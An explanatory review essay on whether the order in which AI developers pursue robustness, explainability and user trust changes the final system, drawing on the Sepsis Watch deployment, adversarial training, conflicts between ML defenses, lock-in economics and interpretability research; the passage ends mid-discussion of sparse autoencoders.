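# The order in which robustness, explainability and user trust are pursued in AI systems

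## What the three properties are and what it means for order to matter

Robustness, explainability and user trust are three properties that developers, buyers and regulators want from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A robust system keeps behaving correctly when its inputs are disturbed, unusual or chosen by an attacker. An explainable system lets people find out why it gave a particular output. A trusted system is one that users are willing to rely on. Regulators' lists of desirable properties also include privacy and fairness.

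Building each property takes work, and so does assurance, the engineering term for producing evidence that a system has the properties claimed for it. Few projects can do everything at once, so teams start with one property and leave the others for later. It is an open question whether the order changes the deployed system or only its cost and delivery date.

### Robustness and explainability

Robustness means that a hospital's warning system, for example, still performs well when it receives a mistyped blood pressure, data on a patient unlike anyone in its training records, or data that someone has altered on purpose. Cresswell (2025) explains in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* that researchers commonly test for robustness with a simulated attacker because they want performance to hold even in situations that nobody foresaw.

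People can read some models directly, such as a small decision tree, in which a person can follow a case through a series of yes-or-no questions to its answer. A deep neural network may contain millions or billions of numerical weights, so developers often add a separate explanation method. LIME, which Cresswell uses as a typical example, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. This gives each feature a score for how much it counted towards that prediction.

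Interpretability is the part of explainability that concerns a model's internal workings. The decision tree is interpretable, but LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it does not make the network interpretable. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that many authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and it does too.

### Trust and trustworthiness

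User trust is users' willingness to rely on a system, whether or not the system deserves it. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) defines trust as a characteristic of the user and trustworthiness as a characteristic of the system.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Miller and colleagues argue that users may trust a system that cannot do its job and refuse to trust one that can. They give the example of a model with a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the two often appear together. But if users trust the model because of its interface, making the model worse would not change their trust, and Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted. Trust is warranted if it would change when the system's actual reliability changed. Researchers can test this by measuring users' trust, making the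 model better or worse, and measuring trust again.

Calibrated trust is user trust that matches how reliable the system is. Jacovi and colleagues write that too much trust leads to misuse and too little leads to disuse. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) makes the stronger claim that people will blindly accept or completely reject even a perfectly safe system if nobody understands it. This claim depends heavily on what "understands" means. A physician may know how often a test is wrong without knowing how the test works, and hospitals rely on this kind of knowledge.

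### One hospital system and three starting points

Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that estimates every hour how likely each adult who arrives in the emergency department is to develop sepsis. A tablet shows a nurse which patients are at high risk, and the nurse calls the physician, who decides whether to treat them.

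The Duke team put predictive performance and clinicians' trust ahead of explainability. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020), clinical leaders cared most about positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be right, and accepted a less interpretable model in exchange for better performance. One reason was that sepsis has many causes but the treatment is largely the same for all of them. An earlier paper on the project, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), describes how the team sought trust by other means, including rigorous documentation and validation at the hospital itself. It also points out that physicians already use laboratory tests whose workings they often cannot explain.

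Other developers have started from explainability. *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* presents xAI-EWS, a hospital warning score that shows the patient-record data behind each prediction. The reasoning is that hospitals struggle to adopt a system when clinicians cannot see the basis for its decisions.

A team that put robustness first might spend its early months deleting laboratory values from the training records, inserting mistyped vital signs and trying the model on patients from another hospital. It would not show nurses the model until the error rate held steady under all these conditions.

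In a 2025 review, *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, some professionals blamed poor acceptance of sepsis alerts on frequent false alarms and low precision, and some blamed a lack of transparency in the algorithms. A team could read these complaints as a reason to start with either performance or explanations, so they don't show which start is best.

### Why all three cannot come first

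Staff and time are the obvious constraints. Duke's innovation group spent over two years on Sepsis Watch before launch, with statisticians, data engineers, nurses and physicians from several specialties, even though the project gave interpretability low priority. Duke's experience seems ordinary. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describes interviews and questionnaires with 21 hospital leaders at 15 US medical centres. Introducing sepsis tools there was complex and resource-intensive, and machine-learning tools met more distrust and confusion than tools based on fixed rules.

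The other limit is that evidence about one property often holds only while the rest of the system stays fixed, and more money would not remove it. Cresswell illustrates this with a fictional bank, SiloBank, that wants to automate its credit card decisions. One team approves the model's robustness and explainability, and another confirms that it treats groups of customers fairly. The privacy team then asks for better protection against information leaks, so the developers retrain the model with a method that limits how much any single record can influence it. Records from underrepresented groups tend to produce the largest corrections during training, and the method shrinks those corrections most. The bank deploys the retrained model, although the fairness team had approved the earlier version, and later discovers that it heavily disadvantages women.

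Work on robustness, explainability or trust can undermine earlier work on the other two. Suppose a hospital retrains its warning system to withstand faulty readings. The explanations its staff had already checked describe the old model, and its nurses learned when to believe an alert from using that model. Calibrated trust depends most on the other work, because nobody can tell whether trust matches a system's reliability until someone has measured that reliability.

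SiloBank could have caught its mistake by repeating the fairness check after retraining, at some expense. The expense of repeating a check, a lasting change in the system, and a conflict between two goals are three different things.

### Trade-offs, delay costs and order effects

Two properties trade off when more of one means less of the other, whatever order a team pursues them in. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists explainability and adversarial robustness as one such pair. It warns that maximising every property at once may be impossible, so organisations may have to decide which to prioritise. "Prioritise" can mean giving a property more weight or working on it earlier, and a team can give robustness the greatest weight but still work on it last.

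A delay cost is the extra money or time a team spends because it took a step late, when the final system is the same as it would have been otherwise. If Duke added explanations to Sepsis Watch now, engineers would have to redesign the tablet screen and nurses would need new training. This would be only a delay cost if the model, the screen and the nurses' habits all ended up as they would have been with explanations from the start.

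An order effect is a difference in the final system caused by taking the same steps in a different order. In its strongest form, foreclosure, an early step makes a later property impossible or impractical to achieve. Trust is an attitude people hold, so the "final system" has to include its users as well as its software.

The Duke project may contain an order effect. An earlier alert system at the hospital had not improved patients' outcomes and had caused significant alarm fatigue, in which staff see so many warnings that they stop responding. The Sepsis Watch team concluded that front-line staff might be the wrong people to receive alerts and sent the alerts to a rapid response nurse instead. The earlier failure seems to have shaped the new design, though nobody knows what the team would have chosen without it.

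| | Final system under the two orders | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off alone | Same, but weaker on one property than a system built for that property only | Can be equal |
| Delay cost | Same | Higher in one order |
| Order effect | Different | Can be equal or unequal |
| Foreclosure | Different, with one property missing | Too high to add the missing property, if anyone can add it at all |

A single project can show several of these together.

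### The swap test

Order matters for a system, x, and two steps, A and B, if applying A and then B to one copy of x gives a different result from applying B and then A to another copy, so that B(A(x)) differs from A(B(x)). Each step must have the same content and receive the same effort in both orders. Otherwise, a difference might come from rushing the second step rather than from the order.

The order of two steps can matter from one starting point and not from another. For example, let A double a number and B cap it at 5. Starting from 3, doubling first gives 6, which the cap reduces to 5. Capping first leaves 3 unchanged, and doubling then gives 6. Starting from 2, both orders give 4, because the number never exceeds 5.

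Some differences are also easier to repair than others. Applying the cap again turns the 6 into a 5, so the two orders agree. But no later step can recover the starting value of 10 from a capped 5, because a starting value of 7 would also have been capped to 5.

Researchers have run this test on real models, often with steps that have little to do with safety. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, compared two ways of shrinking a model: pruning, which deletes its less important parts, and quantization, which stores its numbers with fewer bits. They define the advantage of doing step f₁ before step f₂ as

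$$M(f_2(f_1(\phi))) - M(f_1(f_2(\phi)))$$

where φ is the original model and M is a performance score, higher being better. When they pruned whole sublayers and quantized mildly, to between 6 and 9 bits, the advantage was exactly zero, because the same layers disappeared in either order. When they pruned individual weights and quantized harshly, to 4 bits, quantizing first raised the model's perplexity by about 50 points. (Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text.)

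An earlier comparison, *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024), found that pruning before quantizing worked better in every number format tested, using a pruning method that removes the smallest weights. Kim and colleagues tried a wider range of methods and found that the better order depends on how severe each step is, and that it is usually best to apply the gentler step first. A swap test therefore gives strong evidence about the steps and settings tested, but much weaker evidence about others.

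The order of training data can matter too. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) trained language models on two data sources in opposite orders, keeping the data and total exposure the same, and got different weights. After a single training step on each source, a statistic computed from the two models identified which order had produced which in 92% of cases, against 50% by chance. The trace faded with further training, so a difference that is clear just after the swap may not remain in the finished system.

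The effect of order can be very large. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on a toy arithmetic problem. Two networks that saw the examples in a fixed order on every pass reached 99.5% accuracy on new cases. A network that saw the same examples in a new random order each time had reached only 0.30% after 5,000 passes.

### Adversarial training and the stages of training a language model

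For robustness, the best-known candidate for step A is adversarial training. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In a photograph the alteration may be invisible to a person, yet a network that labelled the original correctly will mislabel the altered copy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the defence in one formula. For a training set of n examples it amounts to this:

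$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{d_i\in S}\ \mathrm{Loss}(w;\ x_i+d_i,\ y_i)$$

Here xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ is its correct label and w stands for the model's weights. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The symbol dᵢ is the disturbance added to xᵢ, and S is the set of disturbances the attacker can use, such as changing each pixel by at most some small amount. The inner maximisation finds the disturbance in S that raises the loss the most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the average loss over the n examples low under these worst-case disturbances.

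In practice, for each batch of examples, the training program moves each input in several small steps towards higher loss, without leaving S. It then updates the weights on the altered inputs.

The protection covers only disturbances inside S, and only to the extent that the search found the worst of them. A hospital that trains its model against small errors in heart rate learns nothing about how the model behaves when someone attaches the wrong patient's record. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary inputs. Under the strongest attacks they tried in 2017, their best network for handwritten digits was more than 89% accurate, and their network for small colour photographs was 46% accurate.

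Developers can use adversarial training from the start or begin it on a model that has already learned its task. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, offer more such choices because their training has stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on sample requests paired with good answers. In preference or reinforcement training, they make the model more likely to give the answers that people, another model or an automatic check rated higher. NIST's list of defences against users who try to draw out harmful capabilities includes safety training both during and after pretraining, so developers can choose when to do it.

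### Which evidence can pass the swap test

Experiments on models can fully test whether order matters, because researchers can copy a set of weights exactly, give the copies the same two steps in opposite orders, and repeat the comparison with other random seeds. An experiment that moves only one step, or gives one order more training, is not a full test, even in a laboratory.

Studies of users can approximate a test of whether order matters. Nobody can return a person to the state they were in before a bad first experience, but an experimenter can randomly assign people to encounter a system's failures early or late, then compare the groups. This measures average differences between the groups over the hours or weeks that the study lasts.

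Records of real projects, whether from safety-critical software or deployed AI, cannot establish that order matters. Duke built Sepsis Watch once, in one order. Comparing it with xAI-EWS, which came from a different project, would mix the effect of order with every other difference between them. Such records can suggest that an early choice persisted, and they are the best source on what late work cost.

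A mathematical proof can establish whether two steps give the same result in either order under stated assumptions, but a real system may not meet those assumptions. Laws and standards show which order their drafters require or permit, whether or not they had evidence for it.

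## Theoretical reasons why order could matter, and why it might not

Order could matter for technical or social reasons. Changing a model to give it one property can undo the changes that gave it another. Once people have built their work around a system, it also becomes harder to change. Critics reply that developers can often avoid the problem by pursuing the properties together, and that further training may erase any difference that order makes.

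### How a later protection can undo an earlier one

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) examines what happens when developers give one model several protections, such as adversarial training, privacy methods, fairness methods, explanations and watermarks (hidden marks that let owners prove a model is theirs). It identifies two ways a later protection can make an earlier one fail.

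One reason order could matter is that training for every goal adjusts the same weights, so training a model for a new goal can wipe out what it learned for an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In an extreme, imaginary case, a model has a single weight, w, and w = 0 is best for robustness while w = 4 is best for interpretability. Training fully for robustness and then fully for interpretability ends with w = 4, while the opposite order ends with w = 0.

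A later protection can also remove a weakness that an earlier one relied on. To watermark an image classifier, an owner can add a small white square to some of the training images and give all those images the same label. The trained model then gives that label to any image with the square, and the owner can point to this odd behaviour as proof of ownership. Attackers use the same trick, known as a backdoor, to make a model misbehave on command. Adversarial training weakens the influence of backdoors, so it suppresses the watermark too.

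Other ways of removing backdoors have the same effect. In one experiment by Duddu and colleagues, a watermarked model recognised the mark on 99.9% of marked clothing images. After extra training on clean images, it recognised the mark on only 10.2%, about the same as a model that never had a watermark.

Some watermarks can be added after adversarial training. One method changes a small share of the answers that a finished model sends to outside users, so that a copy trained on those answers inherits the mark. When researchers added this watermark to an adversarially trained model, the mark transferred perfectly on clothing images and the model stayed robust. A different watermark, added before adversarial training, failed. Because the two watermarks use different methods, this comparison doesn't show whether the order caused the difference.

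The relative strength of the techniques also matters. Duddu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a watermark survived adversarial training because its marks were larger than the perturbations used in training.

### A four-step rule for finding conflicts

Developers can add a protection before training, by changing the data; during training, by changing the procedure; or after training, by changing the finished model, its inputs or its outputs. An older rule holds that two protections work together only if they belong to different stages. Duddu and colleagues replaced it with four steps, S1 to S4:

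- **S1.** Do both protections belong to the same stage? If so, go to S2. If not, go to S3.
- **S2.** Does the later protection make a global change, meaning one that alters the whole model or every training record? If so, the two conflict. If it makes a local change, which affects only some records or outputs, or no change at all, they are compatible.
- **S3.** Does the earlier protection rely on a weakness, as a backdoor watermark does? If not, the two are compatible. If so, go to S4.
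- **S4.** Does the later protection remove that weakness? If so, the two conflict. If not, they are compatible.

Order matters most at S2:

| Earlier change | Later change in the same stage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Local | Compatible |
| Local | Global | Conflict |
| Global | Global | Conflict |
| Local | Local | Compatible |

For example, pruning a finished model is a global change, and altering a few of its answers to add a watermark is a local one. Under the rule, pruning and then watermarking is safe, but the reverse order creates a conflict. Two global changes conflict in either order. The later one overrides the earlier, so the order determines which property the system keeps.

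When several protections belong to one stage, Duddu and colleagues recommend checking the possible orders (six for three protections) until finding one without a conflict.

S3 and S4 leave developers less choice about order. Developers have to prepare the data before they train the model, and train the model before they alter the finished model. They can reverse the order of two protections from different stages only by finding a version of one that works at a different stage, as with the watermark on answers.

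### How well the rule predicted conflicts

Duddu and colleagues first tried the rule on eight combinations that other researchers had already tested. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that it identified correctly. The four-step rule scored 90% and the older rule scored 40%, while random guessing would score about 50%.

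This was a weak test, because the researchers had refined their rule using earlier work, including these results. One correct prediction also depended on a doubtful label. A fairness protection and a privacy protection, which both changed the training data, were compatible in practice. The rule predicted this correctly because the researchers labelled the changes as local, but elsewhere in the paper they class such changes as global. With that label, the prediction would have been wrong and the rule's score would have dropped to 80%.

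They then ran experiments on 30 new combinations, using pictures of clothing and photographs of faces. They trained each combination five times and counted it as a conflict if either protection worked less well than it did alone on either set of images. The new rule scored 86% and the older one 36%. (The new rule had scored 81% before the researchers adjusted the settings of the conflicting pairs, which resolved one conflict.)

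The older rule was easy to beat because it predicts no conflicts between protections from different stages, and every conflict in the experiments was of that kind. Better evidence for the new rule is that it predicted five of the seven conflicts that remained after the adjustments and raised no false alarms.

One of the conflicts that Duddu and colleagues' rule missed involved robustness. An adversarially trained model classified 77% of attacked clothing images correctly, but only 46% after pruning. On face images, accuracy under attack fell from 37% to zero. They suspect that pruning removed weights the model needed for robustness. The rule covers overriding only within a stage, and pruning comes a stage later than adversarial training.

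The experiments also did not test the rule's main claim about order. None of the 30 combinations had a later global change in the same stage. The researchers excluded ten combinations in which both protections change the training procedure, because developers would have to modify the methods or apply them one after the other. They never ran the same two protections in both orders, so only reasoning supports the difference between global-then-local and local-then-global.

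### What the rule leaves out about explainability

Explanations computed after training, such as LIME's scores, do not change the model, so under the rule they are compatible with any protection applied before them. This compatibility is weak evidence of how good the explanations are. Duddu and colleagues counted adversarial training and explanations as compatible, although with adversarial training the explanations' error score rose from 0.12 to 0.22 on clothing images and fell from 0.59 to 0.15 on faces.

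The opposite order is less safe. If a team explains a finished model and then prunes it, the two steps conflict under the rule because pruning makes the explanations out of date. The team can usually compute new ones, so the only harm may be a delay.

Interpretability built into a model is a different case, which Duddu and colleagues do not list. A developer might build it in by penalising complexity during training, which would be a global change. S2 would then predict a conflict with adversarial training, whichever came first. That prediction may be too pessimistic, since Cresswell notes that adversarial training often makes what image models learn easier for people to interpret.

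### How early users can settle the outcome

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) considers technologies that improve as more people adopt them, for instance because vendors learn from each installation and users learn from one another. It shows how the first few buyers can decide which of these technologies everyone else uses.

An earlier version of the model, in Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, has two technologies, A and B, and buyers who arrive one at a time. A buyer's payoffs are

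$$\text{payoff from A} = a + r\,n_A \qquad\qquad \text{payoff from B} = b + r\,n_B$$

where a and b are the values the buyer would place on each technology if nobody else used it, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r is the gain from each one. Buyers have different tastes, so a and b vary between them.

Suppose hospitals are choosing between two sepsis warning systems. System A is easy to use, and system B has been tested more. Three hospitals care most about ease of use, so they value A at 10 and B at 8. Three others care most about testing, so they value A at 8 and B at 10. A system gains 1 point of value for each hospital that has already adopted it.

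| Order in which the hospitals buy | Systems they choose |
|---|---|
| Ease, ease, ease, testing, testing, testing | A, A, A, A, A, A |
| Testing, testing, testing, ease, ease, ease | B, B, B, B, B, B |
| Ease, testing, ease, testing, ease, testing | A, B, A, B, A, B |

In the first row, the fourth hospital prefers B by 2 points, but A's three earlier adopters add 3 points in A's favor, so the fourth hospital and every later one choose A. The same six hospitals produce three different markets, depending only on the order in which they buy. If many more hospitals arrive in random order, one system will eventually gain a lead of three and win all the later sales.

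The winner may be the worse system. Suppose each adopter adds 2 points to B's value but still 1 to A's. In the first row, the fourth hospital still chooses A, by 11 points to 10. If all six hospitals had chosen B, a seventh would value B at 20 or more, whatever its tastes, but if all six had chosen A, it would value A at 16 at most.

Lock-in also becomes harder to reverse as A's sales grow. With the original numbers, a hospital that cares about testing needs a subsidy of just over 1 point to choose B after three sales of A, and more than 18 points after 20 sales.

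Arthur's simple model assumes that buyers must replace equipment when it wears out, so they cannot wait for a better choice. It also assumes that buyers ignore what later buyers will do and that no seller can cut its price to win early customers. Real hospitals can wait, and a regulator can require testing before anyone buys. But foresight may not help much, since Arthur found that buyers' expectations about later choices can strengthen lock-in.

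David Collingridge described a similar problem for governments in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. The Collingridge dilemma, as this is known, is a reason to test early but also to doubt that early tests will find everything. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that remain easy to correct.

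### Whether lock-in is a mistake

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices often shape later ones but deny that the results are usually mistakes. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence (the dependence of outcomes on earlier events).

First-degree path dependence does no harm, as when someone happens to part their hair on the left and keeps doing so for life. Second-degree path dependence leads to a result that people regret but could not have foreseen. Third-degree path dependence leads to a result that people could have avoided, because a better option was available and they knew enough to choose it.

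Their example is the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Beta. If the formats were equally good, VHS's victory was harmless. If Beta later turned out to have more potential, buyers might regret choosing VHS, but they made no error at the time. Choosing VHS was an avoidable mistake only if buyers could have known that Beta was better and found a workable way to choose it together.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that avoidable mistakes are hard to demonstrate, partly because people who stand to lose from a bad choice have a reason to prevent it. They also count the cost of switching, so staying with the old system is not an error if moving to a better one would cost more than it gained.

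This reply does not rule out order effects, since the three hospital markets above differ even if nobody made a mistake. The reply is also weaker when the people who choose a system do not bear the harm it causes. For example, a hospital saves time by buying an untested warning system, but its patients bear much of the risk. Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that a market can fail when some of the people affected have no part in the decision.

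Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, distinguishes the claim that the order of past events matters from the claim that it matters which events happened. People often confuse the two. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. After two red draws and one blue, the urn holds three red balls and two blue, whatever order the draws came in. An early run of red can make red draws more likely for a long time, but the chance of drawing red next depends only on how many times each colour has been drawn.

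Users' trust could work like the urn, with nurses responding only to the total numbers of good and bad alerts they had seen. Early false alarms would then do no more damage than late ones. But order would matter in its own right if first impressions changed how nurses judged later alerts.

Page also points out that increasing returns like Arthur's are not the only source of path dependence. A limited budget can also create it, because a team that spends most of its money on explanations may have too little left to make its system robust. The swap test rules out such cases, but they can occur in real projects.

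### A worked example: adopt first or verify first

Whether to verify a system before people use it depends partly on how much harder it is to repair afterwards. In an invented example, a hospital can use a warning system for up to 12 quarters, and each quarter of use is worth 10 units. The system has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, which would do 30 units of harm per quarter of use. Verification takes two quarters and always finds the flaw if there is one. Repairing it before adoption reduces the total value by 5 units.

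If the hospital verifies first, it gets ten quarters of use, worth 100. It has a 0.2 chance of paying 5 for the repair, which costs 1 on average:

$$10\times 10-0.2\times 5=99$$

If the hospital adopts the system at once and verifies it during the first two quarters, it gets 12 quarters of use, worth 120. On average it loses 12 to the flaw during those two quarters. It may then have to pay for a later repair, at a cost of c:

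$$12\times 10-0.2\times 2\times 30-0.2c=108-0.2c$$

| | Later repair costs 5 | Later repair costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Verify first | 99 | 99 |
| Adopt first | 107 | 96 |

The two choices are equally good when later repair costs 45, nine times as much as early repair. Adopting first is better if later repair costs less than that, and verifying first is better if it costs more.

More generally, suppose verification takes d quarters, each quarter of use is worth v, and a flaw with probability p does h of harm per quarter. Adopting first is better when

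$$c_{\text{late}}-c_{\text{early}} < d\left(\frac{v}{p}-h\right)$$

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 2 × (50 − 30) = 40. If the probability of a flaw rises from 0.2 to one third, the right-hand side falls to zero, and adopting first has no advantage even if late repair costs the same as early repair. The total length of use makes no difference, as long as the hospital repairs any flaw it finds.

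In all four cells of the table the hospital ends up with the same working system, so the difference is only a delay cost. An order effect appears when later repair costs more than 100, the value of the remaining ten quarters of use, because a hospital that finds the flaw after adoption would then do better to withdraw the system than to repair it. In this case of foreclosure, the hospital gives up a system that an early repair for 5 would have saved. Adopting first is then worth 88 on average, or 48 if staff depend on the system so much that the hospital can neither repair nor withdraw it.

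The example measures harm to patients and convenience to staff on one scale, which many hospitals would refuse to do. It also assumes that verification catches every flaw and requires only time. The result depends most on the cost of late repair, and safety-critical software projects have the best records of that cost.

### Working on the properties together

If a team pursues two properties at once, there are no separate steps to swap. In the single-weight example, the team could minimise the total squared distance from both targets:

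$$\min_w\ (w-0)^2+(w-4)^2$$

The answer is w = 2. Neither property gets its ideal value, but neither overrides the other.

Duddu and colleagues found many papers that combine protections in this way, including some that train for faithful explanations and resistance to attack together. They also found that the methods often sacrifice some of each protection or some accuracy, that researchers have struggled to combine more than two protections, and that a method designed for one pair rarely suits another. Cresswell adds a practical problem with combining adversarial training and privacy. The standard privacy method is already slow because it has to process every record separately, and adversarial training adds altered copies of each record.

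Pursuing these goals together cannot remove a real trade-off either. Adversarial training can make it easier for an attacker to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, suggest that side effects like this arise because protections change how much a model memorises. If they are right, adversarial training itself creates the privacy risk, regardless of when a team applies it.

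Cresswell argues that developers should consider all the relevant properties simultaneously, "not in a sequential or siloed manner". Before building anything, they should list the properties, rank them by importance and set up automatic tests for as many as possible. Whenever they improve one property, they should measure the effect on all the others.

The evidence behind this argument is a survey of harmful interactions. Cresswell takes five properties, including robustness and explainability, and gives examples of how work on each can damage each of the others. Many of these are trade-offs, which would exist whichever property was pursued first. The survey also deliberately leaves out helpful interactions, so it cannot show how often the properties conflict.

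Cresswell accepts that it may be impossible to improve some properties together and that teams still need priorities. Automatic tests also cover some properties better than others. A team can measure accuracy under attack after every change, but can measure calibrated trust only after people have used the system for a while.

### Training that erases its past

Even if a team pursues the three goals one after another, later training might erase the effects of the order. The essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes two accounts of how neural networks learn.

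If training is highly path-dependent, what a network learns early persists. Once one part of the network handles a task well, few errors remain to push training toward a different solution. Two networks that start with different solutions may therefore stay different. An early safety measure could have a lasting effect, and tests halfway through training would be a good guide to the finished model.

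If path dependence is low, training leads to much the same result by many routes, and better solutions that appear late replace the clumsy ones learned early. A safety property that seemed stable for most of training could then disappear near the end. For example, according to the essay, adversarial training done halfway through might produce only shallow patches that later training removes.

The essay takes no firm position on whether path dependence is high or low, and commenters suggested that the answer varies between training processes. The training-data experiments described earlier give mixed evidence. Sweeney found that the trace left by the order of the data fades, which suggests low path dependence, while LeDoux's results suggest high path dependence.

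Low path dependence removes order effects only if both orders are followed by the same final training. Suppose one team gives a model safety training and then a long course of general training, and another team does the reverse. If later training erases earlier training, the first team loses its safety work and the second keeps it, so order matters a great deal.

### Conflicts between models and conflicts between values

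Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, questions whether trade-offs between properties of a model are really conflicts between the values behind them. The argument begins with sets of models. Let H_A be the set of models that are almost as accurate as the best one available, and H_C the set of models that are interpretable enough. A team has to give up accuracy for interpretability only if no model belongs to both sets:

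$$H_A\cap H_C=\varnothing$$

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in other ways, so the two sets may well overlap. Teams should check for overlap before assuming they have to choose.

Thinking in sets also shows when order makes no difference. Suppose a team has three equally accurate models. P scores 9 for robustness and 3 for interpretability, Q scores 7 and 8, and R scores 4 and 9. If the team rejects every model that scores below 6 on either property, only Q survives, whichever property the team checks first. But order matters if the team keeps only the model that scores best on the first property, because it discards the others before considering the second. If it starts with robustness, it keeps P and has to make it more interpretable later, and if it starts with interpretability, it keeps R and has to make it more robust.

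Fazelpour also argues that people care more about the decisions they make with a model than about the model itself. For example, one model might make 10 errors in 100 cases, of which a nurse catches 1, while a more interpretable model makes 12 errors, of which the nurse catches 6. The second model is less accurate, but the hospital's decisions are more accurate with it because 6 errors remain instead of 9.

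Interpretability can also fail to achieve its purpose. Fazelpour cites a study in which people lost trust in a model's predictions when they saw that a simple decision tree had produced them. Developers who choose a simpler, less accurate model to win trust could therefore lose trust as well as accuracy.

These arguments weaken the case for unavoidable trade-offs, but one of Fazelpour's examples gives a reason why order could matter. An update can make a model more accurate overall but less accurate in the cases where users had good reason to rely on it. This can damage users' trust and lead to worse decisions, so developers may accept a less accurate update that behaves as users expect. A hospital that adopted its warning system before verifying it could face the same constraint, because any repair would have to suit nurses who had learned when to believe the flawed version's warnings.

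## Experiments on whether robustness training makes a model harder to interpret

Most experiments suggest that robustness training makes a model easier to interpret, rather than leaving its inner workings too tangled to understand later. Adversarially trained image models tend to give clearer explanations than ordinary ones, and in one small language model adversarial training simplified the internal mechanism behind a task. But adversarial training can also make a model lose some of its abilities, and researchers use "interpretable" to mean several different things.

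### Saliency maps of robust image models

A saliency map shows, for each pixel of an image, how much a classifier's score for the predicted class would change if that pixel changed slightly. An ordinary network's map usually looks like noise. In 2019 Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the maps of adversarially trained networks looked much more like the objects in the pictures, and called this an unexpected benefit of robustness.

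Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, looked for the reason. They began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and picks one of two classes according to whether the total is positive or negative. If x is the image and z is the list of weights, the smallest disturbance that can change the answer has length

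$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\lVert z\rVert}=\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\delta|$$

where δ is the angle between x and z. The saliency map of this classifier is z itself, so the classifier is most robust when its map points in the same direction as the image. Take an image with two pixels, (3, 4). If the weights are also (3, 4), an attacker needs a disturbance of length 5. If the weights are (5, 0), a disturbance of length 3 is enough.

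The link is exact only for linear models. Etmann and colleagues also trained neural networks with a penalty on large gradients, which is another way to make them robust. On average, the match between map and image improved as the networks became more robust. But on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found no visible correlation between how hard an individual photograph was to attack and how well its map matched it. On handwritten digits, the match stopped improving once the networks were fairly robust.

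The network in the ImageNet experiments already classified photographs well before further training made it robust. A network can therefore gain clearer maps even when robustness training comes late.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers a newer mathematical explanation. When the attacks used in training are small, adversarial training favours classifiers whose gradients have a small sum of absolute values across all pixels. Keeping this sum small tends to push many of the values to zero, so the saliency map is sparse, with only a few pixels highlighted.

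*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) compares attention maps from robust and ordinary transformers, a type of neural network. These maps show which parts of an image the network draws on. In the robust models, different maps picked out different objects and parts of objects. The ordinary models' maps were mostly sparse and similar to one another, and the researchers judged them much less interpretable, so sparse maps are not always clearer.

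Images may also be a favourable case, because people ignore the tiny disturbances that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore. In other kinds of data, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), robust features may not match anything people can perceive, and adversarial training can make explanations less faithful to the model. A hospital's table of laboratory values may be more like these data than like photographs.

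### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Saliency maps relate a network's outputs to its inputs. To find out what happens in between, researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "contains a wheel" or "is in French". Features are hard to find because many neurons respond to several unrelated ones.

A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is assigned a direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron activity, and these directions can overlap. For example, two neurons can represent two features without overlap, one per neuron, but a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. Activating the third feature then also slightly activates any feature it overlaps with. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active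 at once.

An attacker can make many features slightly active at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the "stop sign" feature by 0.05. Raising one by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to "stop sign", but raising all 100 adds 0.5, which may be enough to change the network's answer. If adversarial training reduces these overlaps, it should make the network easier to interpret as well as harder to attack.

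A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo superposition. It takes the activity of the N neurons in one layer, converts it into a longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and then rebuilds the original activity from that list. Ideally, each entry in the list stands for one feature. A common version trains the autoencoder to minimise

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

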